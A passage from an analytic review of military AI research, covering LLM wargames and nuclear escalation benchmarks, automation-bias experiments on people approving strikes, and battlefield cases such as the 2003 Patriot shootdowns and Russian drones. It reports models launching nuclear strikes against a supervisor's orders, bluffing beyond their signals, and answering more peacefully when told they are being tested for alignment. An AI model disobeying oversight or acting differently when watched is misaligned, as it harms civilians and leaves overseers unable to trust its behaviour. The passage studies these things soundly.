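Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. They suggest that the models may have learned from a scholarly literature that covers how countries escalate more than how they stop, but they did not test this. According to Fujimoto and Benz, Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Such disobedience is closer to loss of control in the strong sense than anything in the original study, where the models only used powers that the researchers had given them.

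Unlike the original study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) included human players. In the game, 214 national security experts in 48 teams dealt with a crisis near Taiwan, in which an American carrier group faced a crowd of Chinese militia boats. The teams first set rules for using a new AI weapon, then had to respond after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams of experts in the same game.

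The models' choices did not differ significantly from the experts' on about half of the 21 possible actions (16 for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o), so the newer models were less like the experts by this measure. The models were more aggressive than the experts in some ways and less so in others. All three were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for targeting. When the instructions included the president's priorities, which began with protecting American lives and ended with avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese boats more often.

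Lamparth and colleagues also described all the players on a team as either strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. These descriptions made no significant difference to the models' choices. A general who used such a model to predict a particular enemy leader's reaction might therefore get much the same answer for any leader.

### Payne's nuclear tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear powers modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once.

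On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then publicly signalled what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both players moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne ranked these on a numerical ladder but showed the models only verbal descriptions.

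Whoever took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a player with a large enough lead won the game. In 95% of the games, at least one player reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning a limited strike on a military target. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which ran for 40 turns without either side going beyond hints that it might use nuclear weapons. In 76% of the games, a player reached the level of threatening the enemy's cities.

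| Model | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These figures may slightly overstate nuclear use because Payne's ladder ranks a threat to destroy cities above a limited nuclear strike. A player that only made the threat therefore counts as having passed the level of tactical use. Payne reports three such threats before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Even if they came from three different games in which nobody later used one, 17 of the 21 games would still include nuclear use.

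GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use more often, and won more, when games had a deadline. Nine games had only a 40-turn limit, and in these it reached tactical nuclear use 17% of the time and lost to every other model it played. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the end won. GPT-5.2 reached tactical use in every deadline game it played and won 75% of them. In one, it was behind on the last turn and reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

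Claude's usual peak was about the same with and without a deadline, so time pressure did not affect all the models alike. The deadline games also used different scenarios. In one, the side that struck first would probably survive, and in another, defeat would mean prison or execution for the leadership. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios. The safer conclusion is that GPT-5.2's restraint depended on its situation, which still makes testing in one kind of crisis a poor basis for certifying a model as safe.

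Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. No model chose any of them, even when it was about to lose. Models de-escalated only by using less violence. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which models chose 45 times, or about 7% of the time.

The game's rules explain at least part of this result, which Payne finds alarming. A player who concedes while the other side attacks loses territory, and the game has no negotiated settlement that would benefit both sides. Several scenarios also include a warning that the player will lose its allies or its standing in the world if it backs down. Payne also classes a return to pre-crisis positions as the status quo, although many diplomats would call it a withdrawal.

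### Accidents in the tournament

Payne also built accidents into the games. Whenever a player chose an action at the level of nuclear signalling or above, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. The player learned that this was an accident, but the opponent saw only the action. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games.

GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because the accident rule escalated the action it had chosen. In one game it had chosen a final nuclear warning, one step below all-out war. In the other it had chosen several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the program moved it up three steps. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once, on the fourth turn of the scenario that rewarded striking first.

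GPT-5.2 did not choose to destroy its opponent's cities, though in one of the two games it had already chosen a nuclear campaign. The number of accidental wars can't be used to estimate how often real ones would happen, because Payne set the odds of an accident and the rule could only make an action worse. The models' behaviour after an accident is more informative. None told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the instructions prompted them to consider doing so, and opponents treated accidents as deliberate, which is the kind of misreading the flash-war argument depends on.

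At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions roughly matched its public signals 84% of the time, but at middle levels they went further than its signals 70% of the time. Payne describes this as deception. But players choose a public signal and a private action separately, which invites bluffing, and bluffing an enemy is different from deceiving one's own commander.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

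A tournament of 21 games is too small to show how often a model would make the same choice again. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) instead used a very large number of single questions in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI.

Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. Seventy-six concern escalation, and the rest concern arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons, and whether to stop another country from building them. In one escalation scenario, an enemy has destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal with conventional weapons. The model, acting as an adviser, must recommend one of five courses: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues put different countries into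 the scenarios and added alarming sentences to some of them, which produced 9,514 questions. Eight models answered each question five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

The share of escalation answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

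The nuclear share depended more on the country being advised than on the alarming sentences. Across models, the share averaged 31% when the adviser worked for North Korea and 10% when it worked for the United States. This difference may not be a bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. Adding that the country's survival was at stake and that some officials favoured a strategic nuclear strike raised the share significantly for three of the eight models, by at most 8 percentage points.

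Some models were hawkish only on certain issues. All eight almost always advised countries against building nuclear weapons, but GLM and Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended against cooperating on arms control about 70% of the time. Yet Gemini was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation in a crisis.

In Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.2 recommended nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 of its escalation answers, yet in Payne's tournament it escalated to nuclear use in all eight of its deadline games. The benchmark had it answer a single question as an adviser, while the tournament cast it as a leader with an opponent, a history of broken promises and a score to protect. This contrast is the best evidence that results in such studies depend on the situation a model is given as well as on the model itself.

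The two studies also differ in that Payne counted whole games with at least one nuclear strike, while the benchmark counted individual answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 choices between the two players. If each choice carried an independent 5% chance of nuclear use, about 80% of such games would include it. On the benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use in 1.9% of its answers, the highest rate of the eight models. Even at that rate, 31 independent decisions would include at least one nuclear strike 45% of the time.

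### From a game to a real crisis

Critics of the sceptics can object that these models are only playing a part. Payne told the models that one of the two leaders was unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, and Gemini, when playing that leader, wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool. A model trained on Cold War histories and thrillers may be continuing the story it has been given. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role. Lamparth and colleagues found that reminding GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the players were only role-playing made no significant difference.

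The objection is also weaker than it seems. Rivera and colleagues point out that an army using a language model would also give it a role, goals and a description of the enemy. If a dramatic briefing makes the model's advice more dramatic, that is a problem in a real headquarters too.

Small changes in wording can have large effects on a model's answers. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. Half of the prompts began with the added sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". This sentence lowered average willingness from about 21 to 7, and willingness fell in all 20 models. It also changed which factor most influenced the answers, from the chance of success in 17 models without the sentence to civilian casualties in 12 models with it.

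This is a reason to doubt reassuring results as much as alarming ones. A model that seems peaceful in a test it can recognise as one may be less peaceful in use. But Chupilkin's questions were also artificial, and his experiment does not show which answer, if either, is closer to what a model would advise in a real crisis.

Fixed lists of actions leave out much of what diplomats do, such as sending private messages, making conditional offers and asking for more information. Jensen and colleagues checked this by adding "None of the above" to a sample of their questions. The models chose it in 19% of the escalation answers and in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, where they proposed conditional cooperation. Most of their alternatives resembled something already on the list, so the list probably distorts the escalation results only a little. Payne's list included ways to back down, and his scoring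 rule is a bigger concern.

The lack of human comparisons is a more serious problem. Payne calls his rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but leaders in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis could have died in a war, unlike players in a game. A fairer comparison would be with people playing the same game. The experts in the Taiwan exercise were often aggressive. A team that had acted aggressively in the first move had a 94% chance of doing so again in the second, and a 65% chance even after de-escalation. Nobody has reported how people would behave under Payne's rules, and Jensen and colleagues have no expert answers to compare with the models' answers.

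Most of the models in these four studies are also out of date. Chupilkin's panel already includes successors such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Researchers have found escalation in every generation of models they have tested, but they changed the game each time, so the results cannot show whether models are becoming more or less aggressive. Rerunning Payne's tournament with current models would be more useful on this point than designing a new one.

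Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Payne writes that nobody proposes to give such decisions to language models. His tournament and the work of Rivera and colleagues therefore test language models in a role that no government says it wants to give them.

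These promises make it much harder to infer from a model's launch in a simulation that a machine will start a nuclear war. But they do not cover conventional operations or stop a model from drafting the list of options that a president sees. The benchmark is closer to this use because its models give advice. However, it does not include an official who reads the advice and decides, and the danger depends heavily on whether that official shows automation bias.

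### Whether inconsistency weakens the sceptics' case

When Jensen and colleagues put the same escalation question to the same model five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions. The figure ranged from 25% for the Chinese model DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. In 24% of cases, the five answers included both a nuclear and a non-nuclear recommendation.

The first of these numbers sounds worse than it is, because a model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time to every question would give the same answer in all five runs only 44% of the time. But such a model would give at least four matching answers to 84% of the questions. The actual figure was 67%, so the answers to some questions must have been much less stable than others. Jensen and colleagues also used a setting that makes answers vary, and they shuffled the order of the options each time. A stricter setting would make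 the answers more repeatable, but not necessarily better.

The multiple-choice format is not the only cause of the inconsistency. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) examined advice that models wrote in their own words. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, rewording a crisis or asking the same question again changed the decisions.

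DeepSeek was among the models most likely to recommend nuclear options, but 78% of those recommendations came in answer to questions where it also gave non-nuclear advice. This inconsistency makes it hard to say that the model has a settled preference for nuclear threats, and it weakens the case of sceptics who claim that language models are warlike by nature. It also makes any single dramatic transcript less reliable as evidence, because another run might have ended peacefully.

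Inconsistency weakens much less the claim that armies may lose control in the weak sense, because a planner who asks a question once cannot know whether the answer is the usual one. On balance, inconsistency is a reason for concern. It would matter less if human advisers were equally erratic, but there is no human baseline to show whether they are.

A headquarters could ask a model the same question many times and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning. This would flag much of DeepSeek's nuclear advice. It would work less well for Gemini, which recommended nuclear use most often of the eight models and was also the most consistent on escalation.

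## Experiments on people who take advice from targeting software

Sceptics argue that the person who approves the software's targets may control nothing. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that decision-support software can degrade the human judgement that compliance with the law depends on. A writer in Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign-policy magazine, goes further: "The officer who approves an AI-generated target is not verifying anything." Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers have made the claim more plausible by describing how they spent seconds on each target in Gaza, though Fortune (2024) could not verify their accounts.

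Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, argues in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that scholars repeat the claim about automation bias without evidence and overlook research in which people facing high-risk decisions were reluctant to rely on machines (algorithm aversion). Both effects are plausible in theory, so researchers have begun to measure them.

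### How to separate overtrust from distrust

In the most useful kind of experiment, a participant looks at a picture and judges whether it shows a friend or an enemy. Software or a human analyst then gives an opinion, and the participant may keep or change the answer. The researchers know the right answer and decide at random whether the advice will be right. When the software disagrees with the participant, there are four possible outcomes:

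| | Participant follows the software | Participant rejects the software's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| Advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

A study that counts only how often people change their answers mixes improvements with mistakes. Researchers have to count both how often people accept bad advice and how often they reject good advice, because someone can avoid one of these errors entirely by accepting everything or rejecting everything. Both errors have killed people. The Patriot crew of 2003 accepted a false identification from their system. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) in *What is Human in Judgment?*

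Including a human analyst shows whether people respond differently to advice from a machine. If they accept bad advice from a colleague just as often, the problem is deference in general, and removing the software would not fix it. Likewise, people who ignore good advice from everyone are stubborn rather than averse to algorithms.

### Random advice from a robot

The most alarming results come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The researchers presented the task as drone warfare and reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the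 participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

In two experiments, participants heard the opinions of a robot that introduced itself as fallible. Its opinions were random, and it disagreed with the participant half the time. In the first experiment, 135 people interacted with a life-sized humanoid robot, either in the room or on a screen, and reversed their answer 58.3% of the time when it disagreed. In the second, 423 people interacted online with one of three virtual robots and reversed 67.3% of the time. They reversed almost as often for a plain machine that showed its opinion in a text box (65.1%) as for the humanoid (67.9%).

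Accuracy dropped when the robot disagreed, from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second, which is worse than guessing. When people's initial answers are mostly right, giving way to random objections lowers their accuracy because they abandon more right answers than wrong ones.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have noticed that something was wrong with a robot that disagreed half the time. That would have been difficult, because someone who is right 72% of the time should expect an independent adviser with 90% accuracy to disagree on about four images in 12, and the random robot disagreed on six. Nobody told the participants their scores. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. They were wrong to think the robot was better, but nothing in the task would have corrected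 that belief, and it made sense for them to give way while they held it.

The experiments had no human adviser for comparison, so they do not show that people trust machines more than they trust each other. A confident stranger might have swayed people just as much. Holbrook and colleagues also say that they did not design the task to model real military targeting. The results are still good evidence that people who cannot check a machine's advice will often follow it, even on a simulated decision to kill.

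### Nine countries and one military academy

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, a thousand in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Sweden. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's. They then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in training.

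Participants changed their answer 23% of the time after receiving advice. A well-trained human was the most persuasive adviser, but among advisers still in training, the algorithm persuaded more people than the human. The public therefore had no general preference for machines, though people seem to expect an algorithm that is still in training to be better than an analyst at the same stage.

Reliance on the algorithm also varied with what people knew about AI. Those with the least knowledge and experience changed their answers about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a little more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding. The fall from 25% to 16% could reflect better judgement or stubbornness, but one of their further analyses supports better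 judgement. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rather than introduced one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, where people could find the answer by looking carefully at the picture.

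Cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9% of these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right and this mistake was impossible. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and background in and attitudes to AI. By either measure, cadets were about half as prone to automation bias as the public.

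Cadets and the public have almost identical figures for algorithm aversion, 44.4% and 45.1%, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. This conclusion is doubtful, because only about half the rounds had correct advice, so rejecting it in 45% of all rounds would mean rejecting it roughly nine times in ten. But correct advice differs from a person's answer only when that answer is wrong, and the cadets answered correctly in 77% of their practice rounds. The figure probably includes many rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the cadets, who had no reason to change their answer.

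The cadets showed no particular aversion to algorithms, changing their answers about equally often for algorithms (6.5%) and human analysts (6.1%). The adviser's record made more difference, as they changed their answers 8.5% of the time for a well-tested adviser and 4.6% for one still in training.

### Israeli personnel and a replica of a real system

The study closest to real targeting is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, the political scientist Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech. They rebuilt the interface and functions of an AI system in military use and tested the replica on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Participants received intelligence from either the software or intelligence officers, then decided whether to approve a strike.

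Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from people, and the difference was greatest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. In their abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers call this strong evidence of algorithm aversion, "contrary to widespread fears of automation bias". The gap closed when participants received more detail about the intelligence.

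This result seriously challenges the assumption that soldiers simply defer to a machine. The study had a large sample of suitable participants, who worked with a realistic system. But the result concerns the difference between two approval rates, and whether officers approve the software's proposals routinely depends on how high the rates are. Suppose officers approved 80 of every 100 strikes based on human intelligence and 70 of every 100 based on software. They would be averse to the algorithm but would still approve most of what it proposed. The abstract and Shereshevsky's essay give the direction of the effect but not its size, and in a sample of 2,015 even a modest gap can be statistically significant.

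A lower approval rate also does not show better judgement. The extra caution could lead an army to miss a legitimate strike if the software's targets were sound. Participants may also have trusted the analysts too much, if the analysts' targets were poor. Shereshevsky himself warns against relying too much on one study.

### Why the results differ

The results clash partly because the researchers counted differently. Holbrook and colleagues report how often people gave way after the robot disagreed, whereas the 23% in the nine-country survey covers all rounds with advice, including those where the adviser agreed. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it contradicted participants about half the time, regardless of how accurate they were. In the robot experiments, people almost never changed an answer after the robot agreed. If the same was true in the survey, participants gave way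 in about 46% of disagreements. In the West Point study's tables, the cadets' overall rate is 14%, or about 28% of disagreements (the text gives lower rates for both groups). These adjusted figures are closer to the 58% and 67% in the robot experiments, but still well below them.

A better explanation for the rest is whether people could check the advice. In the robot experiments, the symbol had disappeared and participants had only an uncertain memory of it. Those who changed their answers had rated their confidence at about 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who kept them. The aircraft stayed on the screen and had features that participants could compare with a guide. In the nine-country survey, people were also slightly more likely to change their answers in the harder rounds.

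An Australian experiment tested this more directly. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed officer cadets short videos of a person who might be a threat and asked them to choose whether to shoot. Some videos had a correct AI label for what the person was holding, some had an incorrect one and some had none. The labels made no significant difference for the first 54 cadets. The researchers suspected that the videos were too clear for the cadets to need labels, so they darkened and blurred them and tried again with 27 new cadets.

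The labels still had no significant effect, but the object did. In one set of clear videos, replacing a rifle with an oddly shaped camera cut the estimated chance of a correct decision from 94% to 32%, because most people shot the person with the camera. The second round had only 27 cadets, who made 324 decisions, or about 108 for each kind of label, so it could easily have missed an effect of ten percentage points. More of them also said that the labels had influenced them once the picture was poor. The clear videos support the idea that people ignore software when they trust their own eyes, but it remains unclear whether they also do so when the picture is blurred.

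Military training could also explain why some people deferred less to the software. In all three military samples, people resisted the software or took little notice of it, and the strongest deference came from civilians. But only the West Point study gave soldiers and civilians the same task, and its two groups differed in more than training. The civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before chatbots had made AI familiar, while the cadets were Americans who answered three years later. Cadets also knew far more about AI, but within the study neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow bad advice. Training is a reasonable guess at what protected the cadets from following bad advice, but the data cannot confirm it.

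High stakes do not by themselves make people distrust advice. The robot experiments gave the most explicit warnings about dead children, yet their participants deferred the most. But those participants were less willing to reverse a judgement that a target was civilian than a judgement that it was an enemy, which fits the Israeli finding that people want more assurance before a strike that would harm civilians. Because the Israeli research varied the expected harm within a single study, its evidence on stakes is stronger than any comparison between studies.

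The detail of the advice seems to matter mainly when people can choose whom to believe. People followed the robot even though it gave no reasons, because they had little else to go on. The Israeli personnel treated software and analysts alike once they could see more of the underlying information. But explanations do not always make people safer. The personnel became relatively more willing to act on the software's intelligence, which is an improvement only if that intelligence is good. Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding increased misplaced trust.

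The experiments count against the sceptics' broad claim that people defer to machines because they are machines. In experiments that included a human adviser, people often trusted the human at least as much as the machine. The narrower claim, that a person's approval is a weak safeguard when that person has no independent view of the target, holds up well. An officer who sees only a name and a score is in much the same position as the participants who had to remember a vanished symbol.

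### The reviewer in a real headquarters

Human review can fail even without automation bias. In the earlier example of a drone that wrongly flags about 20 objects, a reviewer who caught 90% of the false flags missed only two. The West Point results suggest that this is optimistic. If the cadets were as accurate in the main rounds as in practice, they misread about 23% of aircraft on their own, and wrong advice led them to abandon a right answer in another 8% of the rounds where it appeared. They would then have been right in about 69% of those rounds, and a reviewer with that accuracy would miss six of the 20 false flags. Most of those misses would come from the reviewer's own errors, which greater distrust of the software would not prevent.

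Real targeting also differs from the experiments in ways that probably increase deference. In the experiments, the robot, the algorithm and the human analysts were wrong half the time. Useful software would be right far more often, and a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors with aids that are consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varies. Many of the Australian cadets stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake they noticed, whereas an officer using reliable software could see two hundred sound recommendations in a row without a mistake to prompt doubt.

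Participants in the robot and aircraft experiments made ten or twelve decisions each, and the cadets at West Point typically finished the whole survey in 12 minutes. None of them was working a long shift. In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, RUSI, a British defence think tank, attributes reported checks of under a minute to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets and fatigue. Kahn and colleagues believe that the early reports of these checks were probably wrong. If the reports were right, the experiments could not have reproduced the pressure or the fatigue.

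Pressure from superiors may matter more than individual psychology. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing orders could require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Obeying those orders would lead to the same bad strikes, even if the officer had no personal bias. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory, where a commander could set a quota or reprimand someone for being slow.

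The experiments also leave out errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software raised no alarm. A reviewer might correctly reject every bad target on the list but never ask about a school that the software had failed to mark. Nobody dies in an experiment, and no participant loses a friend to a launcher they declined to strike. One reader of Schneier's post wondered whether the Israeli personnel had been more careful because researchers were watching. Another, who summarised the paper's tables, noted that participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. That feeling is probably stronger in a war than in a survey, and it would raise approvals whatever the source of the intelligence.

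Shereshevsky thinks automation bias is a lesser danger than the number of targets software can find. In his example, human analysts might find a hundred lawful targets in a year, while an AI system finds fifty in a day. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have often attacked fewer than they legally could because they were unable to find or strike them all. He and the lawyer Yuval Shany argue that software removes this limit. An officer could check every target carefully, reject every mistake and still oversee far more destruction than before. This argument is theoretical, and Shereshevsky leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software.

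## Battlefield reports of autonomous weapons and targeting software

Battlefield reports, unlike experiments, concern real deaths, but nobody controlled the conditions, and the people who describe the events often have something to gain or hide. The oldest cases are the best documented because two governments investigated them.

### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks and classifies whatever its radar picks up. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it, as the US Army psychologist John Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In that mode it therefore fits the American definition of an autonomous weapon, although its firing logic came from a missile shield of the early 1970s and long predates modern machine learning.

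On 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, the American battery had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

Ivor Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the Patriot battery had followed its rules for self-defence and that no single cause was to blame. The Tornado carried equipment that should have answered the battery's electronic challenge with a friendly code. FlightGlobal (2004) reported a suspected power failure in that equipment, which the aircrew had thought was working. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* lists the inquiry's other contributory factors, including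 the Patriot's criteria for classifying missiles, the Patriot crew's training and the routing of aircraft.

Accounts differ on whether the crew or the automated system fired. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes soldiers acting on the computer's recommendation, whereas Breaking Defense reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time. The British inquiry, quoted in *Machine Failing*, found that the crew "had about one minute to decide whether to engage". This is more consistent with the crew approving the shot than with the crew failing to stop it.

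The word "autonomous" has added to the confusion. FlightGlobal reported that the battery was in autonomous mode and connected this with its communications equipment, so the word seems to have meant that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) advised crews not to use automatic mode and, in what may well be a separate piece of advice, warned against "autonomous fire units".

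Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it with a missile, but nobody was hurt. Commanders had meanwhile told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, which let the system stay in automatic mode but prevented it from firing until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Hawley describes how this precaution failed about a week later. Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters, intending only to prepare, gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries under him were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile, and homed in on a nearby US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

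This is probably the clearest public example of loss of control in the weak sense. The officer did not intend a launch, but the system launched because of a setting he had forgotten or never knew about. Whether he could have corrected it in time is disputed. An Army board decided that he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight and recommended a reprimand. Hawley attributes this to hindsight.

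The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot a substantial success against missiles in the published summary of its classified inquiry. Batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended; eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. But the board found that the electronic identification system "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and that a battery could be almost cut off from other radars. The crews followed a largely automatic procedure and had learned to trust the software. That would suit a mass missile attack, but in Iraq there were only nine such enemy missiles and some 41,000 friendly flights.

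These figures give two different error rates. Two of the eleven targets that Patriots fired at (18%) were friendly aircraft, but two losses in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. Both rates are correct. They differ so much because nearly everything in the sky was friendly, which is the base-rate problem from the example of the 1,000 objects. *Machine Failing* also counts the F-16 episode, in which the Patriot did not fire, and so arrives at three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25%.

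Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. He blames the shootdowns on naïve trust in the system and on crews who had not learned how to supervise it. He calls an automated weapon with a badly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system". If he is right, whether the crew that shot down the Tornado pressed a button matters less than it seems, because they had a minute to act, their screen showed a missile, and they had been trained to believe it.

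### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The first widely reported claim that a drone had hunted people by itself concerned Libya. In March 2021, the United Nations panel monitoring the country's arms embargo reported that forces allied with the Tripoli government had pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander, in 2020. The panel classed the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter with an explosive charge, as a lethal autonomous weapon and said such weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. New Scientist and other outlets then reported that drones might have attacked people autonomously for the first time.

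The panel wrote that drones or autonomous weapons "such as" the Kargu-2 had hunted down the convoys and "remotely engaged" them. This wording doesn't establish that a Kargu-2 carried out any particular attack, and "remotely" suggests that an operator was involved. The panel also didn't name anyone killed by a Kargu-2.

The chief executive of STM, the drone's maker, said that it could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. He had an obvious interest in denying the story, and his company had advertised the drone's on-board machine learning. But the wreckage of a drone that can fly with or without a pilot looks the same either way. Only data from the drone's memory could show how it was flying, and no such data from Libya has become public. The case is therefore poor evidence that the drone killed anyone on its own, though it is decent evidence that a drone advertised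 as capable of autonomy reached a civil war.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

Ukrainian investigators had much more evidence six years later. On 6 July 2026, small winged Russian drones called Molniyas attacked a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. One hit a wall and exploded before reaching the station's propane tanks. Yildirim (2026), in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48.

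The claim that software chose the target comes from a New York Times investigation of 24 August, which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises in detail. The newspaper relied on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators. Dozens of headlines followed, but they repeat the investigation without independently confirming it. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian agency report, puts the claim more cautiously than most, saying that the Ukrainians believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the drone's final target.

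They reached this conclusion by elimination. Each clue makes some explanation unlikely and leaves others open:

| What the investigators reported | What it makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had no antennas for contact with an operator | A pilot who steered by radio | A flight to fixed coordinates |
| None of the group of about six was transmitting | A hidden radio link that sent back video | A flight to fixed coordinates |
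| Each carried a camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars | A simple autopilot | A camera used only for navigation |
| The computer held images of the terrain | A drone that depended on satellite navigation | Whether people or software chose the target |
| Its code showed which kinds of target it had learned to recognise and attack | A drone that could only fly to a point | Whether this code picked the target on this flight |

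The missing radio link matters because Russia and Ukraine normally use machine vision only after an operator has marked the target on a screen, and an operator without a link cannot do that once the drone is in flight. A pilot could instead have steered the drone through a fibre-optic cable, which needs no antenna and gives off no radio signal, but investigators would probably have noticed the cable's spool.

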